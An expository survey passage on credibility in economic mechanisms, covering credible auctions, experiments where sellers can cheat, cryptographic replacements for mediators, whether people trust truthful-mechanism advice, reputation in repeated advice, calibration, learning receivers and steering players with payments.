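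Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximise revenue and in which only the winner pays. Bidders know their own values, which come independently from the same distribution. The researchers prove that such an auction can have any two of three desirable properties, but never all three:

| Auction | One sealed bid per person | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
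| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The first-price auction is credible because winners pay what they bid, so they can check the price themselves. But this rule also gives bidders a reason to bid below their value. Honest bidding can be the best strategy regardless of what others do only if the winner's price depends on the other bids. When bids are sealed, the auctioneer sees all of them before naming the price and can misreport the other bids to the winner.

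In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Rowena values the item at 10, so she should stay in until the price reaches 10. Suppose again that values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 and that the item is worth nothing to the auctioneer, so the best minimum price is 5. Colin drops out at 6. The auctioneer could secretly pretend that Colin is still bidding, but knows only that Rowena's value is above 6. Selling now brings in 6 for certain. Rowena would stay in up to 7 with probability 3/4, so pushing the price to 7 would bring in 5.25 on average, and pushing it to 9 would bring in only 2.25. With sealed bids, the auctioneer would have seen Rowena's bid of 10 and could have charged her 9 without risk.

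This reasoning doesn't require anyone to watch the auctioneer. However, real auction houses sometimes announce fake bids, known as "chandelier bids", and Akbarpour and Li note that the law allows Christie's and Sotheby's to do so. In their model, the risk of losing the sale deters fake bids above the best minimum price, but a real auctioneer can have other motives or misjudge the bidders.

The first-price auction's credibility also depends on the model. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) gives the seller a private cost, so bidders don't know the lowest price at which selling is worthwhile. The seller can then profit by changing the minimum price as bids come in, while each bidder still sees what looks like an ordinary sealed-bid auction, so even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is not credible. The ascending auction can still be credible, but the descending or "Dutch"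 auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, may not be.

A designer can avoid the trilemma by making part of the process public. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes an auction by Ferreira and Weinberg that uses a secure blockchain, a shared public record that the auctioneer can't alter or censor. Bidders first post encrypted bids and reveal them only after everyone has posted, so the auctioneer can't invent a 9 after seeing Rowena's 10. The auctioneer could still post several fake bids beforehand and reveal only the most useful one, so anyone who fails to reveal a bid pays a penalty. For a broad class of value distributions, the auction maximises revenue, makes honest bidding the best strategy and is credible. Chitra and colleagues later replaced the blockchain with any public broadcast channel.

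### How sellers and bidders behave when cheating is possible

In *Credibility in second-price auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2023) tested what happens when a person runs the auction and can cheat. They recruited 285 people at the University of East Anglia. In each of ten rounds, two buyers with private values from 0 to 100 bid for an item, and a third participant, the seller, kept the revenue. Groups changed every round, so sellers could not build a reputation.

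In one treatment, a computer ran an honest second-price auction, and in another it ran a first-price auction. In the third, participants learned the rules of a second-price auction, but the seller saw the bids and could charge the winner anything up to their full bid. In theory, the seller should always charge the full bid, so buyers should bid half their value, as in the first-price auction.

| Auction | Predicted bid, as a share of value | Estimated bid, as a share of value | Seller's average revenue |
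|---|---|---|---|
| Honest second-price | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |
| Second-price, seller free to cheat | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |

Of the 48 sellers who could cheat, 45 did so at least once and 23 every time, but only six always charged the full bid. On average, sellers took about 60% of the gap between the two bids. They cheated more often when the gap was larger, so they noticed what they could gain.

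Buyers bid less when the seller could cheat, but they still bid too much. If every seller took 60% of the gap, risk-neutral buyers in equilibrium would bid 1/1.6 of their value, or about 63%. Buyers also bid too much in the first-price auction, so gullibility about sellers explains only part of the overbidding.

The sellers' restraint seems to come partly from reluctance to break a rule, even one that nobody enforces. Dianat and Freer ran another treatment with 72 people, giving sellers the same choices but leaving the second-price rule out of the instructions. Sellers then took 27 percentage points more of the gap. Buyers anticipated this and lowered their bids to 75% of value, almost the same as in the first-price auction.

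Bids in the honest auction varied a lot, which the average doesn't show. Only 18% exactly matched the buyer's value, and 39% were above it. Removing the chance to cheat was not enough to make most people bid honestly.

### Replacing a mediator with encryption

Auctioneers aren't the only intermediaries who can secretly change the rules. The mediator who drew one of three pairs of instructions in Chicken could have done so too. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 how two players can make the draw themselves, so that neither controls it and each learns only their own instruction. Applied to Chicken, a basic version of their protocol works like this:

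1. Rowena lists the three pairs of instructions in a random order, encrypts each instruction with a key that only she can undo, and sends the list to Colin.
2. Colin can't read the list. He picks one pair at random and disguises the encryption so that Rowena can't tell which pair he chose. He also adds a secret random number to his own half and sends the pair back.
3. Rowena decrypts the pair. She can read her own instruction, but Colin's half looks like a random number, which she sends to him.
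4. Colin subtracts his secret number and reads his instruction.

If either player randomises honestly, all three outcomes are equally likely. To prevent cheating, the players attach zero-knowledge proofs that they carried out each step correctly. If one player is caught cheating or stops early, the other punishes them, which in Chicken means going straight. The cheat then gets at most 3, by swerving.

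Rowena learns her instruction first, so she could stop the protocol if she doesn't like it. She would rather finish, because "swerve" is worth 5 to her on average and "straight" is worth 9. This holds for any correlated equilibrium, because a player who best responds to what they know expects at least as much as the other player could limit them to as punishment for stopping.

The protocol assumes that neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption. With the protocol, Rowena no longer has to trust the mediator's draw, but she still has to believe that Colin will follow his instruction.

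With more players, some may form a coalition. In work published in 2006 and 2008, Ittai Abraham and colleagues studied groups in which up to *k* players collude for their own gain and up to *t* others behave in arbitrary ways, perhaps because of faults or unknown motives. They worked out how many players, *n*, the group needs to replace a mediator by talking among themselves:

| What the players have | Condition | Players needed if *k* = *t* = 1 |
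|---|---|---|
| private channels only | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
| known payoffs and a punishment for cheats | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| a public broadcast channel | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 |
| encryption and a reliable registry of public keys | *n* > *k* + *t* | 3 |

The last two conditions give only an approximate guarantee, so a player might gain a very small amount by deviating. The registry in the last row lets players confirm who signed a message, so they have to trust whoever set it up.

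### Whether people believe that honesty is best

Few participants in a school match or an auction will run a proof checker, and an official's assurance may not convince them. Barthe and colleagues quote a report on school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard the advice, but "few parents actually trusted this message". They instead relied on their own mistaken theories of how the match worked. In an Israeli match for graduate places in psychology, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misreported their preferences even though reporting them truthfully was a dominant strategy.

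In an experiment at Osaka University, groups of three students bid for two identical items over 25 paid rounds, under a version of the second-price rule that makes honest bidding best. Some groups also received a sheet stating that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their values, whatever the others bid. On the same sheet, the experimenters asked them to consider whether this was true and left the choice to them.

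With the advice, 46.9% of bids equalled the bidder's value, compared with 20.6% without it. Students might have followed the advice to please the experimenters, so the experimenters gave other groups the same sheet in an auction where winners paid their own bids and the advice was false. There, the share of bids equal to value rose only from 5.8% to 8.3%. Most of the effect in the first auction therefore doesn't seem to come from a wish to please the experimenters.

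Brânzei and Procaccia wondered in a footnote whether people would report truthfully if someone falsely told them that a mechanism was provably truthful. In this experiment, few did. The false claim was unusually easy to reject, because it's easy to see that bidding one's full value gains nothing when the winner pays their own bid. The true claim was harder to confirm, and students who answered every question correctly on a quiz about the second-price rules responded to it more strongly than the others. Even so, slightly more than half of the bids in the advised groups were dishonest, and this share hardly changed between the first and second halves of the session.

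Correct advice doesn't always help. In *Lying through Their Teeth*, Guillen and Hing (2013) asked 109 people at the University of Sydney to rank four schools worth $20, $15, $10 and $5 to them. Each person competed once against three computer players. The experiment assigned places using top trading cycles, a truthful mechanism in which students in effect trade their priority at one school for a place at another. The local school was worth $15, so people might have been tempted to rank it above the more popular $20 school.

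Before ranking the schools, some participants saw the right advice, which was to rank the schools in order of value because the mechanism rewards honesty. Some saw the wrong advice, which was to be realistic and put a good local school first. Others saw both pieces of advice or neither. The experimenters presented the advice as something one might read in a newspaper or hear from others, and did not endorse it.

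| Advice | Participants | Ranked all schools truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26 | 73% |
| right | 28 | 50% |
| wrong | 29 | 28% |
| both | 26 | 42% |

The groups were small, and the difference between no advice and correct advice was significant only at the 10% level, but there is no sign that correct advice helped. Guillen and Hing conclude that many people who were truthful without advice didn't understand why truthfulness was best. They may have copied the values they had been given, and advice of any kind may have made them treat the ranking as a strategic problem. In the questionnaire, almost half of the truthful participants said they would have changed their ranking if they had known the computer players' preferences, which should make no difference in a truthful mechanism.

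Who gives the advice may matter too. Guillen and Hakimov (2018), in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, ran a field experiment with first-year economics students who had to write an essay on one of three topics. Most wanted the same topic, so the experimenters used top trading cycles to divide the students equally among the topics. Students received a description of the mechanism, a statement that honest ranking was best, or both. They ranked the topics more truthfully when given the statement and less truthfully when given the description. The statement came from the people running the assignment, while the correct advice in Guillen and Hing's study had no named author or endorsement.

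Details about rewards can have the same effect as details about a matching mechanism. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson studied a payment rule, common in economics experiments, that rewards people for honestly reporting how likely they think an event is. Participants already knew the correct probability, but when the experimenters fully explained the rewards, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were truthful every time. Truthful reporting was most common when the experimenters left out the numbers for the rewards.

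The rule pays a prize with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and 1 − *q*² if it doesn't, where *q* is the reported probability of the event. Suppose the true probability is 20%. An honest report wins the prize 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 84% of the time. A report of 30% wins 83% of the time, so lying lowers the chance of winning only slightly. Someone may notice that the lie raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the event happens and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if it doesn't, but give too little weight to the second case being four times as likely. The false reports did tend towards the middle of the scale, as this explanation predicts.

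People can also misreport because stating their preferences is difficult, even if they accept that honesty is best. In laboratory experiments for *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2025) asked people to rank options that combined several features, such as a university, a subject and a tuition fee. Of the reporting methods they compared, a sequence of choices produced the most accurate reports and made the final assignments more efficient.

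## Repeated advice: reputation, track records and learning

The parents in Denver and New Orleans who distrusted the advice on ranking schools had little chance to test it, because most families go through a school match only a few times. An employer who hires the same adviser's students every year can compare each recommendation letter with how the student turned out. The adviser then has a reason to be honest even without a contract, because a lie today may reduce the adviser's influence later.

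### What one lie costs

Suppose one student graduates each year and, as before, one in three is excellent. The employer eventually learns how good each student was, and never listens again after catching a lie. Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. It is below 1 if the adviser is impatient or the relationship might end.

An honest adviser expects 1/3 a year, so the future is worth

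(1/3)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δ / (3(1 − δ)).

A false recommendation brings an immediate gain of 1. Honesty is worthwhile if lying would lose at least that much in future value, which requires δ to be at least 3/4. If the employer discovers only half of all lies, the expected loss is half as large, and δ has to be at least 6/7.

An adviser with δ = 0.9 values the future at 3, and so will not lie for the usual gain of 1 but would lie for a single gain of 4. A long honest record on small matters is therefore weak evidence about a large one. A known end date also undermines trust. The adviser has nothing to lose by lying about the last student, so the employer ignores the last letter. The adviser then has nothing to lose the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

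The employer may also find the threat hard to carry out. Ignoring an adviser who would now be honest lowers the employer's payoff by 1/3 a year, so after a lie both sides would gain by agreeing to start afresh. An adviser who expects this has less to fear from lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that when the players can renegotiate like this, the receiver always gets less than the best payoff that repeated play could otherwise support.

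### Advisers of unknown character

The argument that starts from the last year changes if the employer thinks the adviser might be honest. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied receivers who are unsure of an adviser's motives and can learn about them only from what the adviser does. A bad adviser may then give accurate advice for a while to build a reputation, and exploit that reputation later.

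For example, suppose the adviser will write only two letters, a year apart. There is a 1/3 chance that the adviser always tells the truth. Otherwise the adviser is strategic and recommends everyone in the second year. The employer should follow the second letter only if the adviser is, in the employer's view, at least 50% likely to be honest.

In the first year, a strategic adviser with a weak student can lie and gain 1, or write "don't hire". If strategic advisers tell the truth half the time, "don't hire" raises the employer's probability of honesty to (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2. The employer is then willing to follow the second letter, which is worth 1 to the adviser. The adviser therefore gains the same from truth and lying, and is willing to mix them. The first letter is worth following too, because only a third of weak students get a recommendation.

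If there were only one letter, a 1/3 chance of honesty would not make it credible, because two thirds of weak students would get a recommendation. It is enough here because the strategic adviser wants the second letter to be believed. If the second letter were worth less to the adviser than the first, the adviser would take the gain from the first. This is a reason to begin with small decisions. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that the stakes grow over a relationship when the two sides' interests may conflict sharply.

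Reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, a decision maker chooses a number equal to their estimate of the probability that the state is 1 rather than 0. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, and a bad one always wants a higher number. Suppose the adviser's information is right nine times in ten. In the last round, the message "1" moves the decision to 0.63 if the decision maker sees a 50% chance that the adviser is good, and to 0.83 if they see a 90% chance. A good reputation makes true advice more effective, so a good adviser values it.

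Bad advisers say "1" more often than good ones, so saying "1" damages an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be correct. A good adviser with evidence for 1 may therefore say "0" so that later advice is believed. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist, has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy, and recommends it anyway for fear of seeming racist. If the good adviser cares enough about the future, the messages carry no information. Caring about reputation still restrains bad advisers and helps to identify them, so the decision maker may end up better or worse off overall.

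### Why a good record cannot fully replace commitment

The letter-writer could get 2/3 per student by committing to recommend half of the weak ones. In *Persuasion for the long run*, James Best and Daniel Quigley ask whether a sender who cares about future credibility can do as well. Their main example uses the same numbers, with an online seller, products and customers in place of the letter-writer, students and employer. If every customer can see the seller's whole record, the seller averages at most 1/3, no matter how patient the seller is.

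The obstacle is the coin toss. To recommend some bad products and not others, the seller must be indifferent between the two. A false "buy" brings in 1 today, so it has to cost exactly 1 in lost future sales. That cancels the gain from every lie, and the seller keeps only the income from good products, as under full honesty. In general, a patient sender's average payoff is at most

Σ *p*(θ) × (the lowest payoff from any message the sender uses in state θ).

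For the seller this is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.

Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender can match the commitment payoff if customers observe quality perfectly and the best rule under commitment involves no randomness. The threat of punishment then keeps the sender to the rule, so customers never have to punish.

Errors in reviews lower the seller's average further, because an honest seller sometimes gets a bad review for a good product and customers have to punish the seller as though it had lied. If a review is correct with probability *p*, the average is (2*p* − 1)/(3*p*), which is 0.30 if reviews are 90% accurate and 0.22 if they are 75% accurate.

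One remedy uses a coin and a cup. Before learning the quality, the seller looks at a coin hidden under a cup. The seller may recommend a bad product only if the coin shows heads, and the customer lifts the cup after deciding whether to buy. Later customers can then check whether the seller kept to the rule. With accurate reviews, this restores the full 2/3. (Geffner's lottery over fines worked in a similar way.)

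When reviews are noisy, a "review aggregator" can do better by hiding most of the record and publishing only a good or bad rating. It counts the bad reviews after a long run of sales. If there are too many, it shows a bad rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the seller. Errors in the reviews average out over a long run, so a seller who lies no more than promised almost always gets a good rating.

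The customers must not know when the next count is due. A seller who is well under the limit near the end of a run will recommend everything, and customers who knew this would stop listening. Customers who don't know how far the run has got can respond only to the seller's average behaviour. The seller can then earn close to 2/3, but customers gain almost nothing, just as the employer gained nothing from the best letters.

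A real disclosure rule had effects in the direction the model predicts. From 2002, American brokerages had to publish how their recommendations were distributed. Studies that Best and Quigley cite found that the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and that prices responded more strongly to them.

Uncertainty about how much the sender dislikes lying can also restore some of the benefit of commitment. In Pei (2020), *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, the sender has a psychological cost of lying that only the sender knows. If the highest cost that receivers think possible is close to the gain from a lie, a patient sender's best equilibrium payoff is close to the commitment payoff.

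In Luo and Wolitzky's *Marginal Reputation* (2024), receivers see past messages but never learn what the sender knew. The sender can still earn a reputation for using each message with a certain frequency. This reputation secures the commitment payoff if the sender strictly prefers the promised way of assigning messages to every other way with the same frequencies. The letter-writer doesn't meet this condition, because the adviser does equally well if letters are swapped between students.

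### Trust as a score to build or spend

Online buyers usually see a seller's score instead of its history. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones whose score lies between 0 and 1. Buyers read the score as the share of bad phones that the seller admits are bad. Admitting that a phone is bad moves the score a small fraction of the way towards 1, and a detected lie moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. Good phones and undetected lies leave it unchanged.

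If the seller lies about a share *u* of bad phones, and the platform detects a share γ of the lies, the score settles around

(1 − *u*) / (1 − *u* + γ*u*).

If a seller misdescribes half of the bad phones and 30% of those lies are detected, the seller appears to buyers to be honest about 77% of bad phones (0.5/0.65), when the true figure is 50%.

In the researchers' main numerical case, 30% of phones are good, and a buyer gains as much from a good phone as they lose on a bad one. The share of buyers who accept a recommendation equals the probability they give to the phone being good. At a score of 0.77, that is 65%. The seller recommends 65% of the phones (all of the good ones and half of the bad) and so sells about 42% of all phones. This is the best the seller can do, compared with 30% for a seller who is always honest or always lies.

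If buyers knew the detection rate and corrected the score for it, only 46% would accept a recommendation, and sales would fall to 30%. The seller's whole gain from managing the score therefore comes from unrecorded lies.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, if the score moves slowly, a seller who repeatedly builds it up through honesty and then exploits it does no better than one who holds the best steady score. Any gain made while the score falls is lost while rebuilding it. In their simulations, however, cycles do better than a steady score when demand is seasonal, as do long phases of honesty and lying when switching between them is costly.

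The model assumes that these buyers respond to the score by a fixed rule. Other work finds cycles of reputation when fully rational buyers see limited records.

### Calibrated forecasts

Some advisers give probabilities, and a listener can compare these with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, the events that the forecaster called 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other number. In symbols, let *n*(*q*) be how many of the first *n* forecasts were *q*, and let *f*(*q*) be the share of those occasions on which the event happened. Calibration means that

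Σ |*f*(*q*) − *q*| × *n*(*q*)/*n*

tends to zero as *n* grows, where the sum runs over all the forecasts used.

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, connect this idea to the mediator's lottery. If two players meet repeatedly, make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves, and play a best response to their current forecasts, the long-run frequencies of play approach correlated equilibria, even though no mediator recommends moves.

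Chicken shows why. With the payoffs used earlier, Rowena should swerve when she thinks Colin is more than 40% likely to go straight.

1. Take all the rounds in which her forecast was 50%. Because she is calibrated, Colin went straight in about half of them, so swerving was her best response to what he actually did in those rounds.
2. The same is true for every other forecast above 40%.
3. Now pool all the rounds in which she swerved. Colin went straight in more than 40% of them, so she could not have gained by going straight in all of those rounds instead.
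4. The same argument applies to the rounds in which she went straight, and to Colin's choices.

Step 3 is the obedience condition for "swerve", except that it uses Rowena's own forecast instead of the mediator's instruction. The record of play therefore satisfies all four inequalities for Chicken in the long run.

Foster and Vohra also show that for every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated rule leads to it. Calibration alone therefore doesn't determine which one players reach, and they could end up at the lottery that pays 4.5 each and often sends both straight. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) specifies that the convergence is in the average of play over time, so the players' actions can keep changing from round to round.

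Calibration is also a weak test of an adviser. Suppose the letter-writer states in each letter the probability that the student is excellent. Writing "33%" for every student is perfectly calibrated but useless. Writing "50%" for all excellent students and half of the weak ones, and "0%" for the rest, is also perfectly calibrated, but this is the rule that gains the employer nothing. Full honesty would pass the same test. An employer needs to check how well the forecasts separate excellent students from weak ones, as well as whether they are calibrated.

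A poor record can also be ambiguous. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), which concerns people who delegate to AI systems, the adviser's honesty and ability are both hidden, so a string of confident mistakes could result from dishonesty or a lack of ability.

### Receivers who learn from results

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the employer knows the prior and the adviser's rule. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies an employer who knows neither and learns from experience how to respond to each message. The adviser makes no commitment and can change the rule every round.

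Regret measures how well the receiver learns. It is how much more the receiver could have earned by always giving the same response to a given message. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Many simple learning methods achieve this, including ones that mostly choose what has worked best so far and occasionally try something else.

Suppose an employer hires recommended students as long as those recommended so far have been worth hiring on average. The adviser is honest about the first 150 students and then recommends all of the next 150. The employer gains 50 from the first group, loses 50 on the second, and hires 200 of the 300 students. The adviser averages 2/3 per student, the same as with commitment, and the employer ends up with 0.

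With only two actions, the adviser can't do noticeably better than this against a no-regret employer. With three or more, Lin and Chen show that a sender can sometimes do much better than with commitment, because the receiver may let profits on one option pay for losses on another. Here is an illustration, in which an investor always buys the fund with the best total so far, starting with A:

| Days | A pays per day | B pays per day | Investor buys | Investor's total gain |
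|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2 | 1 | A | 20 |
| 11–20 | −1 | 0 | A | −10 |
| 21–30 | −2 | −1 | B | −10 |

The investor breaks even. Always buying A would have lost 10, and always buying B or buying nothing would also have broken even, so the investor has no regret. Yet buying nothing on the ten days when the investor owned B would have saved 10. B's early record, from days when the investor didn't own it, made B look attractive while it was losing money.

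A stricter standard, no swap regret, rules this out. It requires that the learner could not have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it was played. Lin and Chen prove that a sender facing such a learner can't get noticeably more than the commitment payoff in the long run, even if the sender knows the learning method. The result assumes that the learner has no private information.

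The sender can also come close to the commitment payoff by using one fixed rule that leaves the receiver a small margin for error. But the sender can fall short of that payoff by more than it can exceed it, because a receiver who is nearly indifferent loses little by ignoring a recommendation that may matter a lot to the sender. If average swap regret is 0.01, the excess is of the order of 0.01 and the shortfall can be of the order of 0.1.

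The sender may be learning too. Zu's *Leveraging Robustness for Information Design in Uncertain Environments* studies platforms that don't yet know how common each state is. One example is Uber, which tells drivers how long they can expect to wait for a passenger at an airport. The method makes only recommendations that users should follow under every distribution of states still consistent with the data.

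The letter-writer should therefore start cautiously. After 100 students, a third of them excellent, a standard 95% interval for the true share of excellent students begins at about 24%, so the letter-writer should recommend only 32% of weak students. After 10,000 students with the same share excellent, this rises to 48%. The average loss from this caution shrinks to zero over time.

### A randomised test of how far sellers can push

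The four automated sellers that Galat and Rizoiu entered in a competition also had the chance to use up buyers' trust. The obedience threshold is the largest share of bad units a seller can recommend before buyers should stop listening. If it is 1 or more, buyers should obey even a seller who recommends everything. In each game, a code computed from the game's identification number set the share of bad units the seller recommended at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so nobody could choose it to suit the opponent. The researchers registered their tests in advance and did not look at the sellers' results until a fixed stopping time. They assigned 7,391 games and used 6,425 in the main analysis.

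In the sales figures above, recommending everything raised sales only where buyers should have followed the advice. Sales still rose, but by less, when buyers didn't know what a good unit was worth and so couldn't calculate the threshold.

Sellers who recommended everything made their extra sales early. Buyers bought from them 78% of the time in the first round, but by the sixth round this had fallen to 46%, the same as for honest sellers. Persuasive wording made no clear difference compared with a standard message or a bare "yes" or "no".

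Later comparisons outside the registered test suggest that buyers need more than the bare minimum. Recommending everything seemed to reduce sales when the threshold was between 1 and 2, and to raise them when it was above 2. The statistics also treat games as independent, although the same opponents could return and the pool of players changed from hour to hour.

### Hiding experiments among good recommendations

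A platform often learns about an option only when somebody tries it. Each user would rather let others experiment, so a promising option may go untested. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry showed how a platform can get users to experiment by controlling what each user knows about earlier results.

Suppose visitors to a town arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants. A is worth either 1 or 7 to every visitor, with equal probability. B is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. On average A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, so the first visitor goes to A and reports to the platform.

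If A turns out to be worth 1, the second visitor should try B. If A is worth 7, the second visitor would rather go there, although later visitors would benefit from knowing about B. The platform can use this rule for the second visitor:

- if A is worth 1, recommend B;
- if A is worth 7, recommend B with probability *x*, and otherwise recommend A.

The visitor knows the rule but not what the first visitor found. On average, a visitor who follows a recommendation to try B gains 2 if A is worth 1 and loses 4 if A is worth 7. The visitor should follow it if 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × *x* × 4 ≥ 0, so the platform can set *x* as high as 1/2.

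The third visitor is easier to persuade, because "try B" might now mean that the second visitor found B worth 12. The platform can therefore recommend B whenever it is still untested, and the visitor should follow the advice. From the fourth visitor on, the platform has results for both restaurants and sends everyone to the better one, which is worth 6 on average. If it had published every result, nobody would have tried B after learning that A was worth 7, and later visitors would have averaged about 5.4.

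The second visitor averages 4, the same as without a platform, and takes a risk that benefits later visitors. Like the letter-writer, the platform faces a temptation, because it would learn faster by always sending the second visitor to B. But a visitor who expected that would refuse to go, so visitors must believe that the platform keeps *x* at 1/2 or below.

Mansour, Alex Slivkins and Vasilis Syrgkanis extended the approach to options whose quality varies from one visit to the next. The platform then needs many trials. It can hide each one by giving the doubtful option to a randomly chosen visitor in a larger group, while the others get the option that looks best so far. This works only if the platform could learn something that makes the doubtful option the better choice. If everyone knew that A was worth exactly 4, no recommendation could persuade a visitor to be the first to try B.

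### Steering with payments

A platform that can't persuade that visitor could pay them instead. Payments can also move players from one equilibrium to another, sometimes at almost no cost. Suppose Artemis and Calliope are used to hunting rabbits, and a mediator promises 8 to anyone who hunts stag alone. A lone stag hunter now gets 8 instead of 0, which is more than the 7 she would get by hunting rabbits too. Hunting stag together still pays each hunter 9, and one who switched to rabbits would get 8. Each hunter therefore does better by hunting stag whatever the other does, and once both hunt it, the mediator pays nothing.

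Players who learn by trial and error will take time to settle on both hunting stag, and the mediator will have to pay for some rounds in which only one of them does. But the average payment per round can fall towards zero because both hunting stag is an equilibrium without payments. In the robbers' prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each robber at least 1 in every round to keep both silent.

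To reach a correlated equilibrium, a mediator has to send recommendations, and can reward players for following them until they learn that obeying is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 how to steer no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium, even if the mediator sees only the outcome of each round. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to a mediator who doesn't know the players' payoffs and has to find the best equilibrium while steering them.

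In outline, the mediator learns payoffs by making offers. Suppose Calliope prefers rabbits to a lone stag hunt by some amount between 0 and 8. The mediator offers her 4 to hunt stag. If she still hunts rabbits, the amount is above 4, and the next offer is 6. Each offer halves the range, so ten offers narrow it to less than 0.01. But each offer takes many rounds to test, because Calliope has to learn how to respond. Measuring payoffs twice as precisely takes about four times as many rounds, and no method can do much better.

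The mediator then computes the best equilibrium for its own goal and steers the players towards it, while continuing to learn. Over *T* rounds, the average shortfall from that equilibrium shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/4), and the average payment roughly as *T*^(−1/8). Halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, and halving the guaranteed limit on payments takes about 256 times as many.

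Players must believe that the mediator will make the promised payments, and the mediator must be able to rely on the players to learn. A far-sighted Calliope might refuse an offer of 7.5, hoping for a larger one. Yorulmaz and Başar's model rules this out, because a player who keeps turning down a profitable offer builds up regret.
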